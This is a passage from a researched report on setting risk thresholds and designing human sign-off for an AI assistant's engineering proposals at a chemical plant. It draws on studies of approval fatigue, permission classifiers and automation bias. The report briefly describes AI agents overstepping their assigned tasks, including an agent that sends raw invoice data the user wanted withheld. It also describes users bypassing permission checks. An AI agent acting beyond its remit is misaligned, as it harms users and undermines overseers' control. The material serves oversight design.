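| Cost of reviews | 61,500 euros | 467,500 euros | 406,000 euros |

The 812 extra reviews flag ten more hazards, at 40,600 euros per hazard. The engineers would stop about eight of the ten, at about 51,000 euros per hazard stopped. That is worth paying if an unstopped hazard costs 1 million euros, but not if it costs 40,000. A manager who looked only at the total for the looser setting would see an average of about 5,000 euros per flagged hazard and might not realise that the last ten cost eight times as much each.

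The calculation assumes that the engineers stay equally careful with more than seven times as many flags. If the extra work lowered their catch rate from 80% to 71%, they would stop about 66 hazards under either setting, and the plant would have spent 406,000 euros without stopping any more hazards.

Even the looser setting releases 9,065 proposals with seven hazards among them, or about 1 in 1,300. That is above the cut-off of 1 in 1,600, so by the cost rule the plant should review these proposals too. If there were only five hazards, it should release them. The plant can't measure its miss rate precisely enough to tell five from seven, and reading all the proposals would take about 4,500 hours.

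### When review capacity is fixed

Most plants couldn't find 4,500 hours at short notice. With a fixed number of hours, the plant should rank proposals by the loss that an hour of review would prevent, and work down the list until the hours run out:

Loss prevented per hour = p × r × L / hours needed

Suppose a change to an alarm setting has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100,000 euros, and an engineer can check it in ten minutes. A piping change has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 500,000 euros but takes four hours to check. If checking either change reduces its expected loss by 80%, the alarm check prevents an expected loss of 9,600 euros per hour of review, compared with 5,000 for the piping check. The engineer should therefore check the alarm setting first, even though the piping change is more dangerous.

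The plant can estimate the value of extra review time from the first proposal its engineers don't have time to read. If they can read only proposals with at least a 2% chance of a million-euro loss, reviewing the next one on the list would prevent an expected loss of almost 16,000 euros. The plant should buy more reviews if it can get them for less than that.

Proposals that the engineers have no time to read should wait rather than go live. Lonkar recommends setting a maximum error rate and a maximum review load together. If no threshold satisfies both, the system doesn't qualify to run automatically. The plant would then have to hire reviewers or limit how many changes the assistant can propose, much as Meta caps the number of changes from each runbook.

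### Two thresholds for three tiers

The plant has a second threshold, between sign-off by its own engineer and outside review. Suppose outside reviewers charge 20,000 euros and catch 95% of hazards, while the engineer costs 500 euros and catches 80%. For a loss of 1 million euros, outside review is worth the extra money when:

p > (20,000 − 500) / ((0.95 − 0.80) × 1,000,000) = 13%

The plant should therefore release proposals below 1 in 1,600, send those above 13% to outside reviewers and have its engineer review the rest. For a loss of 100 million euros, outside review would begin at 0.13%. If those reviewers caught no more than the engineer does, they wouldn't be worth their fee at any probability.

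Other schemes refuse the riskiest cases automatically. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives both thresholds for such schemes from the costs of each type of error and of a review, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. If wrongly refusing a harmless change costs 10,000 euros and a review costs 500, automatic refusal is worthwhile only when the chance of a hazard exceeds 95%. Below that, paying an engineer to review every change is cheaper than wrongly refusing the harmless ones.

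Doctors have a similar scheme, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. If a disease is unlikely enough, the doctor neither tests for it nor treats it. If it is likely enough, the doctor treats it without waiting for a test. In between, the doctor orders a test. The width of this middle range depends partly on the test's accuracy.

Muric and Minton study how to choose the two thresholds when the number of reviews is limited. If all errors are equally bad, people should review the cases whose probability is closest to 50%, where an automatic decision is most likely to be wrong. This would be bad advice for the plant, which never refuses a proposal automatically, so any proposal that isn't reviewed goes live. There, a proposal with a 90% chance of being hazardous needs a reviewer more than one with a 50% chance.

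### Absolute and percentile cut-offs

An absolute cut-off releases proposals whose risk is below a fixed probability, such as 1 in 1,600, while a percentile cut-off releases a fixed share of proposals, such as the safest half.

Suppose the plant installs a new assistant and the number of hazardous proposals triples from 100 to 300 a year. A rule that releases the safest half still releases 5,000 proposals. If this half contains 11.5% of the hazards, as it did in the test of Meta's best model, the number of released hazards rises from about 12 to about 35. The numbers of releases and reviews would stay the same, so the plant could not detect the change from them. With an absolute cut-off and up-to-date calibration, fewer proposals would qualify for release, and the engineers would soon notice their queue growing.

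Percentiles also waste time when proposals improve. If the number of hazards fell to ten, the plant would still review 5,000 proposals.

A percentile is useful when staff time is the main limit. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* explains that Meta holds back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends because fewer engineers are available to repair faults. For release decisions, an absolute cut-off is safer and easier for outsiders to judge. When Meta moved its percentile cut-off from P25 to P50, for example, it didn't publish the incident probability at either point.

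The plant could use an absolute cut-off to decide which proposals may go live and percentiles to plan the engineers' week. If the share of proposals below the cut-off drops from its usual half to 30%, someone should investigate before clearing the queue.

### Losses that nobody can price

For a loss of 10 billion euros, the cost rule gives a cut-off of 1 in 16 million. To show that a group of proposals was that safe, the plant would need to see about 48 million of them without a hazard. No score could justify releasing a proposal with a possible loss that large, so severity alone has to determine the tier.

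Some plant managers will refuse to put a price on a death. They can instead set a maximum acceptable rate for each kind of serious error, as nuclear regulators do with their numerical risk limits. In Lonkar's framework, a system may run automatically only if the upper confidence bound on every critical error rate is below the limit for that error, so a very low rate of spoiled batches can't make up for too many gas releases.

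Testing several limits requires more evidence than testing one. If the plant checks five limits at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 25%. To have 95% confidence in all five together, it should check each at 99%.

### Hard triggers

A hard trigger protects the plant when a low score shouldn't decide the outcome. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can hide a critical failure. For example, if the plant averaged five ratings, a change that scored 100 for danger to people and 0 on the other four would average 20 and go live.

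Any change that could kill someone or remove a safeguard should therefore trigger review. Review is also needed where there is no relevant experience to base a score on, such as when a design uses a fluid the plant has never handled, or where the law requires a named person to approve the work. Changes to the scorer, its thresholds or its logs should trigger review too, because a mistake there could affect every later decision.

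Triggers work best on facts that a simple program can check, such as an equipment tag number. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's review system excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, including "test", so that it doesn't release changes to testing tools automatically. This rule is easy to enforce, but a runbook with a misleading name would get past it.

A trigger can also depend on a series of events. Anthropic stops its coding agent and calls the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, it ends the session. The plant could do the same when the engineer has refused two versions of an alarm change and the assistant proposes a third.

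Each trigger adds work, and the cost rule can help determine how much is worthwhile. If 200 proposals a year involve safety devices, reviewing them all costs 100,000 euros. At 1 million euros per hazard and an 80% catch rate, the trigger pays for itself if those proposals include one hazard every eight years that the score would have released. Several years without a refusal are therefore weak grounds for removing the trigger. If a trigger covered a third of all proposals, however, the engineers might start approving them out of habit.

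### Noisy scores and safety margins

Suppose the plant escalates proposals that score 80 or more, and a proposal that averages 76 has a standard deviation of 5 between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 0.8 standard deviations above the average:

(80 − 76) / 5 = 0.8

The proposal will cross the threshold of 80 about 21% of the time. A proposal that averages 84 will likewise fall below 80 as often, and miss the escalation it should have had.

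A safety margin reduces the number of missed escalations. If the plant wants a proposal that averages exactly 80 to escalate at least 95% of the time, it has to lower the operating threshold by 1.645 standard deviations:

80 − (1.645 × 5) = 71.8

The drawback of a threshold of 72 is extra review, because the proposal that averages 76 will be escalated about 79% of the time instead of 21%. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation if the runs vary independently, so the threshold could rise to about 76 with the same protection.

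The plant needs this margin if its experts have decided that everything with an average score of 80 or more must be escalated. It doesn't need one if it calibrated single-run scores against outcomes and then applied the cost rule, because the calibrated probabilities already account for the noise and a margin would count it twice.

A margin for noise also gives little protection when every score shifts. The largest shift between model versions in Sunkavalli's test was equivalent to 13 points on the plant's scale, which would exceed the 8.2-point margin.

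### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past results to choose a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a target. The plant takes n past proposals and finds out which were hazardous. For each possible threshold, it counts k, the number of hazards that would have gone live without review. A threshold qualifies if:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Adding 1 to k accounts for the possibility that the next proposal is a released hazard. Sending every proposal to a human would be safe but useless, so *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) recommends choosing the most useful threshold that meets the target.

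Suppose auditors have labelled all 10,000 of the plant's proposals. If the target is 0.2%, a threshold may release up to 19 hazards, so the current setting qualifies with 17. If the target is 0.1%, the limit is nine, and only the looser setting qualifies, with seven. With only 100 labelled proposals, the plant couldn't meet either target, because even a threshold that released no hazards would give 1 / 101, or about 1%.

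The guarantee is that, averaged over the possible samples of past proposals, the next proposal has at most a 0.2% chance of being hazardous and going live without review. The 0.2% is a share of all proposals, so the plant's scorer could meet the target and still miss nearly a fifth of the hazards. The plant could instead control the miss rate by applying the formula only to its 100 known hazards. The bound would then be 18 / 101, or about 18%, at the current setting and about 8% at the looser one. Under either guarantee, the miss rate could still be much higher for piping than for software.

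*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) explains that the standard method also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The number of hazards released without review meets this requirement, because a stricter threshold can only reduce it, but the total number of hazards that reach the plant might not. A stricter threshold also gives the engineers more to read, and they may miss more.

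#### When the proposals change

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new proposals must be so similar to the old ones that shuffling them together would make no difference. This assumption fails if the plant installs a new assistant or starts a new kind of project.

*CORA* (2026) tested conformal risk control, without such a change, on an agent that operates phone apps. The target was for at most 5% of actions to be both harmful and allowed to go ahead. The chosen threshold interrupted about 10% of actions and kept the harm rate to 2.42%. But every threshold tested kept the harm rate well below 5%, so the result doesn't show that the method was necessary.

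Thresholds performed worse in tests where conditions changed. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) set a threshold meant to flag 10% of robots' decision points. On a different set of tasks, it flagged 39%, and half of all task attempts led to an escalation. The extra flags only wasted reviewers' time, but a change that made the threshold flag too few decision points would have let problems through.

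*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* compared a fixed conformal threshold with one that adjusts as new results arrive. When the test data came from a later part of the same source, the fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 set-ups and the adjustable one in only one. When the data came from a different source, both missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of these cases, so they could meet the 10% target only by declining to answer almost all of them.

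Adjusting the threshold also requires prompt results, which the plant won't have for slow failures such as leaking welds.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) suggests measuring how far the mix of cases has shifted and recalibrating before the old threshold is likely to exceed its limit. It also found that separate thresholds for different roles within an agent's tool calls were more reliable than a single one. On unfamiliar sets of tools, fixed thresholds for each role met the target in 19 of 24 conditions, compared with 14 for a single fixed threshold and 12 for conformal control applied to everything together. This is a reason for the plant to set separate thresholds for piping and software, if it has enough labelled cases of each.

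Another option is to limit how much a new assistant's behavior can differ from the old one's. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a trusted policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The plant could apply the same idea informally by first allowing a new assistant to propose only the kinds of change that the old one made. Even the formal method may need recalibration if the assistant's requests start to change.

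### Fixed or adjustable thresholds

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that people are tempted to move them when they become inconvenient. A manager with a project deadline and forty proposals in the queue can clear half of them by raising the threshold from 30 to 40. Lonkar insists that organisations choose their limits before they see test results and don't relax them after seeing the errors. If the plant tries twenty thresholds on the same test and keeps the one that looks best, that threshold's good result is probably partly luck. Fixed thresholds also make it easier to compare one year with the next.

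A fixed threshold can become wrong as conditions change. The harm a hazard could cause changes when the plant starts storing a more toxic liquid, and the catch rate changes when an experienced engineer retires. Meta deliberately adjusts its threshold, from the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends to 50% during periods of very high use such as Black Friday, when an outage would affect more people.

It is probably best for the plant to fix the acceptable risk and the method of calculation, and let the threshold change when the inputs do. The number of proposals in the queue shouldn't be one of those inputs, because a plant makes many of its changes during its annual shutdown, and a threshold that loosened as the queue grew would be loosest then.

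Loosening a threshold should require more evidence than tightening it, because an unnecessary review costs the plant 500 euros, while a missed hazard could cost 1 million euros. To show that a group of proposals has a hazard rate below the cut-off of 1 in 1,600, the plant would have to review about 4,800 of them without finding a hazard, assuming its reviewers would have recognised one. If 1,000 such proposals arrive each year, this would take almost five years. The plant can tighten the threshold the same day if an audit finds a hazard in a proposal that would have been released because of its score.

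## Designing the human sign-off

If the scorer flags a hazardous proposal and the reviewer signs it anyway, the hazard still reaches the plant. The scheme's catch rate is therefore a product:

Scheme's catch rate = scorer's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate on flagged hazards

Of the plant's 100 hazards in the year, 83 are flagged. If the reviewer is a process engineer who recognises 80% of the flagged hazards, about 66 are stopped and 34 of the 100 go live, compared with about 11 stopped and 89 live if the reviewer recognises 13.6%.

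Because the scorer's flag rate and the reviewer's catch rate multiply, the plant gains most by improving the weaker one. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of flagged hazards, a scorer that flagged 93 hazards instead of 83 would stop one or two more a year. Raising the reviewer's catch rate to 50%, with the scorer still flagging 83, would stop 30 more.

The cost calculations for the thresholds are based on a reviewer who catches 80% of problems, which is optimistic. In the studies below, people reviewing the work of AI agents caught between 13.6% and about 76%.

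### One dangerous command per session

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, published in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

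Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. Its published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to flag a command before stopping it would have caught 13.0%, close to the product of the two rates (12.1%). Letting either one stop a command would have caught 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands.

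The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve with less thought as requests accumulate. The classifier's rate didn't change. Some of the fall may have another cause, since testers who approve everything quickly could also get through the most requests.

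Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and they decided only whether to let a coding agent run a command. Anthropic calls them developers in its chart and professional testers in its text, so it is hard to know how many understood what the command would do. The comparison leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. An earlier version of the classifier did far worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested.

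People do better in other settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. The session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were oversteps. Approval also varied with the type of action. 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only 35% let the assistant read private messages.

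A second group in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven oversteps. The plant's queue has about the same mix, with 83 hazardous proposals among the 123 flagged. This group blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, no better than the people who saw every action. The oversteps were mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12, and an engineer would probably be stricter about a shut-off valve. Still, the plant shouldn't assume that a queue of mostly real hazards will make its reviewers careful.

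### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the harm done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm rating of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

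Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The selection of flagged sessions is a bigger problem, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of each group its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones:

Manual: 1% × 6.3% = 0.063% of all sessions
Automatic: 3% × 2.4% = 0.072% of all sessions

The automatic sessions would then be slightly more harmful overall. Nothing suggests that these are the real shares, but a 2.6-fold difference would be enough to cancel the result.

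The grading may also favor auto mode. If the model that graded the sessions overlooks the same harms as the classifier, auto mode will look safer than it is, and Anthropic describes no human check of the grades. The comparison is decent evidence that clicking through permission requests doesn't protect programmers very well, but it provides little evidence about how well a review works when an engineer spends half an hour on a drawing.

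### Single permissions and whole plans

Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This may be because people review plans far more carefully, and Anthropic says that users scrutinise them more often.

The gap doesn't prove it, though. A plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If users objected to 3% of steps, and a plan had 16 steps, the share of plans they rejected would be:

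1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

So the same level of scrutiny could produce both figures. Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach, and rejecting a plan wastes little because no work has been done yet. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad ones users accepted.

There are better reasons to have people approve plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval as a remedy for fatigue because it replaces many requests with one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents ask for confirmation only at the end, when a wrong assumption may already have spoiled everything built on it. However, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how often users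 encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

The plant should ask the process engineer to approve the plan before the assistant starts a large design. Approving a plan doesn't settle the details, so the plant should also ask for her signature on the exact values before anything takes effect.

### Extra reviewers at Meta

Paraspatki and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials of extra human review. They took 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta and gave about half an additional recommended reviewer, along with the dismissible warning. Authors could clear the warning by getting that reviewer's approval or by adding a way to switch the change off safely.

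Over five weeks, authors in the treated group abandoned 13% more changes than those in the control group, and reviewers wrote 9% more long comments. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% in relative terms. The time from publishing a change to finishing with it rose by only 0.45%. The number of outright rejections didn't change detectably, perhaps because authors withdrew weak changes after reading the comments.

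The lower final scores are hard to interpret because authors could avoid the extra approval by getting below the threshold, which gave them a reason to reduce the score whether or not the change became safer. The increases in comments and withdrawals are a better sign that people examined the changes more closely, but they don't show that fewer incidents followed.

Incidents would have been hard to compare in a trial of this size. At Meta's usual incident rate and with its best published model, about one in a hundred of these risky changes would cause an incident, which is roughly 80 incidents in each group. Chance could easily hide a one-fifth drop in that number. The plant has only 123 flagged proposals a year, far too few to run such a trial on accidents, so it will have to measure its reviewers some other way.

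### Who may sign

The signer has to be able to find faults that every automatic check has missed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted fault of this kind. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. The six beginners fixed 16.7% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%, but with groups this small, the size of the gap is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

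If the plant's reviewers had the same catch rates, a beginner would stop about 14 of the 83 flagged hazards and an expert about 47. The plant should therefore choose someone who knows the tank, even if a younger colleague is much better at using the assistant.

The sign-off shouldn't rely on how sure the signer feels. In 34 of the 43 cases where a participant missed the fault and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of the difference must be time spent fixing the fault. If someone approves a piping change after 40 seconds, it is worth reviewing again.

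The signer must also be free to refuse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that how closely practitioners examined an agent's actions depended on time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. A project manager who will miss a deadline if the change waits is a poor choice of signer, however well qualified.

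The plant could test its signers by adding old proposals with known hazards to their queue, with a block that stops these from going live whatever the signers decide. If an engineer caught 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. That range is wide, but it would distinguish her from a reviewer who catches 13.6%. Telling her afterwards which hazards she missed might also help her catch more. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

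### What the signer must see

Many approval requests give the reviewer almost nothing to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

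*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

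| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Combining them into one statement, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Combining them made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either display. Half the requests in this test were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert.

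Summaries can also mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, a flowchart of the agent's process did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable.

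For the tank alarm, the request should include the original instruction in the engineer's own words, the tag number, and the old and new values. It should also state that, with the new value, the tank would overflow two minutes before the operators could close the valve. Each figure behind that statement should link to the instrument or drawing it came from. If the filling rate is missing, the request should show that it is missing. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be reversed, which at the plant would mean separating "restore the old setting" from "recover the spilled liquid".

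### How many requests a day

People who receive too many approval requests find ways to stop them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that almost half of the active users of its command-line tool have written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean that a check is unnecessary. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating it as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue.

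At its current setting, the plant flags about one proposal every two working days, which requires an average of 15 minutes of review a day. The looser setting produces 935 flags a year, or nearly four a day, which take about two hours to review. Both workloads are manageable on average, but the annual shutdown could be a problem. If 40% of the year's flags arrived during the shutdown's 20 working days, the engineer would receive two or three a day at the current setting and 19 at the looser one. She would need more than nine hours a day to review 19 properly.

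The limit should be based on how long a proper review takes. If the engineer has two hours a day for half-hour reviews, she should receive four, and the rest should wait or go to another qualified person. None of these studies tested half-hour engineering reviews, so the plant should use its planted hazards to check whether four is too many. The limit should not be based on the 50 requests in Anthropic's study, because those took seconds.

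Alertness can fade even when there are few requests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true effect may be weaker.

The choice of AI system also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 proposals a year, that is a difference of 960 reviews.

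Letting users write their own rules didn't solve the problem in Yan's study. A third group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received fewer requests than people who approved everything, but blocked only about 40% of the oversteps. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead. If the plant knows it would never accept a change, such as disabling the overflow alarm, it should forbid the change outright instead of asking someone to sign off on it.

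### Whether to show the score first

A risk score can help a reviewer notice a hazard, but it can also lead them to overlook one they would have caught on their own. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, can cause this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

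| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but a wrong suggestion still misled many of the experts. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help.

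Real practice may be less worrying. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, an analysis of doctors' notes couldn't distinguish doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those who hadn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, which is what matters for a sign-off.

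If the engineer records her own judgment and a reason before seeing the score, the plant can get most of the score's benefit without this risk. The program then shows her the score and its rationale, and she can change her answer. If she wanted to approve and the rationale includes the seven minutes needed to close the valve, she can check that figure. The plant should keep both answers, because comparing them shows whether the score leads her to correct mistakes or to drop valid objections.

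Hiding the score isn't enough, because the engineer knows that any proposal sent to her scored between 30 and 70. The plant could conceal this by mixing in the released proposals it already audits at random, without labelling them. With all 500 of the year's audits mixed in, the share of hazards in her queue would fall from two-thirds to about one in seven, and she might become less alert. Mixing in fewer, perhaps one for every flagged proposal, would be a reasonable compromise.

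### When nobody answers

When an automatic review fails, the request can go to a person, as in Yan's permission program, but that person may not answer either. The simplest rule is never to count silence as approval. If 5% of the plant's 123 requests expired unanswered each year and went live, about six proposals would skip review, and about four of them would be hazardous.

Meta can let a change go live when nobody objects, because the change, unlike a proposal in the plant's middle tier, has already passed every check for release.

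The plant should set a time limit for each kind of work, perhaps four hours for an urgent repair and two days for anything else. If the request is still unanswered at the limit, it goes to a named deputy with the same qualifications. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the existing design stays in place. The tank alarm, for example, would keep sounding at 80%, which is annoying but safe. A leaking valve isn't safe to keep using, so if the proposal was to replace one, the operators should shut that line down under their normal procedures until someone can sign.

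Some requests will expire because the signer can't judge them with the evidence supplied. Hossain and colleagues found that when part of the record was missing, blocking every action with incomplete evidence cut their agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks to 76.7%. They suggest telling the reviewer exactly what is missing. The plant could go further and return the proposal to the assistant to add the missing pressure rating before the engineer sees it.

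### When a second signature is worth its cost

A second engineer needs to read only the proposals that the process engineer has approved. If the process engineer catches 80% of the 83 flagged hazards, she approves the other 17 or so. If she also approves all 40 harmless proposals, an instrument engineer acting as the second reader would have about 57 to read, at a cost of about 28,000 euros.

If he catches 80% of the remaining hazards, he stops 13 more, at roughly 2,100 euros each. The 80% figure is probably too hopeful, because the hazards she missed are the difficult ones. If he catches only 30%, he stops five, at about 5,700 euros each, which is still far cheaper than loosening the scorer's threshold, which cost about 51,000 euros for each additional hazard stopped.

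The same reasoning gives a cut-off for requiring a second signature. If the second review costs 500 euros and catches 30% of hazardous proposals, and a hazardous proposal would cause a loss of 1 million euros, the second signature pays when the chance that an approved proposal is hazardous exceeds 1 in 600. In the plant's middle tier that chance is about 29%, so a second signature is worthwhile. If the loss would be 5,000 euros, the cut-off rises to 33%, and one signature is enough for that tier.

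These savings disappear if the process engineer becomes less careful because she knows that someone will check after her. With a colleague who catches 30% of what she misses, two signatures stop fewer hazards than one if her own catch rate falls below about 71%:

0.71 + (0.29 × 0.30) = 0.80

The plant can reduce this risk by having both engineers record their judgments separately, and by reporting planted hazards against each name.

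The second signer should also know things the first does not. In a later trial on 5,372 changes, Paraspatki and colleagues tested a new method for recommending the extra reviewer, and the people it chose wrote 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. But attention to the author's earlier work made up 35% of the method's definition of a good reviewer, while experience with the files made up 25%. A reviewer chosen this way will probably engage with the change but may share the author's assumptions. For the tank alarm, an operator who has closed the inlet valve by hand would be a better second signer than another process engineer, because the operator knows how long closing it takes.

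## Deciding which designs need outside review

Under the cost rule, the plant should send a proposal to outside reviewers when the chance of a million-euro hazard exceeds 13%. Older safety regimes rarely rely on a single probability. US nuclear rules combine fixed questions about a change with limits on the risk it adds, and the main standard for electronic safety systems also specifies how independent the reviewer must be.

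### Eight questions about a nuclear change

US reactor operators make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires them to obtain a licence amendment before making any change that meets at least one of eight criteria.

Four criteria concern increases in known risks. A change needs approval if it would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident the operator has already analysed, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two criteria concern new risks and apply if the change could cause a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The seventh applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material. The eighth applies if the operator departs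 from the calculation method in its approved safety analysis.

Any change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, is a hard trigger because it needs approval regardless of its size.

The criteria don't offset each other, so an operator can't make up for a new type of accident by making an old one rarer, as it could if it added or averaged ratings. At the chemical plant, the tank-alarm change would clearly make an overflow more likely. Under rules like these, the process engineer couldn't have approved it alone, even though its score of 55 put it in her tier. She could still have rejected it on her own, because only approval needs the outside reviewer.

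The operator applies the criteria to its own changes. It must write down why each change didn't need approval, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. A wrong decision could therefore be in effect for up to two years before the NRC receives the summary. That would be far too long for the plant, whose assistant would make 20,000 proposals in that time.

The eighth criterion is useful for anyone who scores proposals with software. If an engineer changes the calculation method and the design together, a better result may come from the method alone. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, explains in its background discussion that operators have to analyse the situation before and after a change with the same valid method. Likewise, if the plant compares the risks of an old and a new design, it should score both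 with the same version of the scorer.

### How much added risk the regulator will consider

Once a change needs approval, the operator can support its application with an estimate of the added risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges these estimates. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the core. Engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the chances of many sequences of failures.

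| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, normally without requiring a figure for total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

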